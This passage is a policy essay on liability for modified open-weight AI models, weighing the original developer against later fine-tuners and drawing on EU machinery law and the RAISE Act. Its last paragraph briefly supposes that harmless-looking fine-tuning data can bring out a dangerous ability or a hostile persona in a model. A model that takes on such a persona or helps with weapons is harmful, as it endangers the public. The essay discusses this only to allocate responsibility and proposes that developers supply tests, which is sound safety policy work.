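The case for keeping responsibility with the original developer is mainly that it knows how it trained the model, employs people who can test for dangerous abilities, and can test more cheaply. One thorough set of tests before release costs much less than the same tests repeated by thousands of small firms, most of which couldn't do them. Some modifiers are anonymous, and many couldn't pay for the harm they caused. A developer responsible for foreseeable modifications would also have a reason to build safeguards that are harder to remove.

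The argument against holding the developer responsible is that the modifier chooses the data, the tools and the use, often years later and without telling the developer. Under EU machinery law, a factory that substantially modifies a robot cell becomes its manufacturer for the same reason. If the developer had to answer for everything others did with its model, it would probably stop publishing weights. Universities and small companies would then depend on a few large suppliers, which could change or withdraw their models at will.

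The RAISE Act allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a catastrophe, but it does not specify when that argument should succeed.

The machinery rules suggest dividing responsibility by what each party could have found out. A developer that publishes a model can find out whether a modest amount of fine-tuning would let it help someone build a weapon, and should be responsible for that risk. The developer can't find out whether training on a company's old customer letters will make a chatbot rude or biased, but the company can, by comparing its version with the original on the same questions.

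Responsibility is harder to divide when a harmless-looking dataset brings out a dangerous ability or a hostile persona. The modifier had no reason to suspect the data, and the developer never saw it. But the developer could have supplied a short set of tests with the model, and the modifier could have run them. If the developer supplied none, it bears more of the responsibility, because the modifier probably wouldn't have known what to test for.
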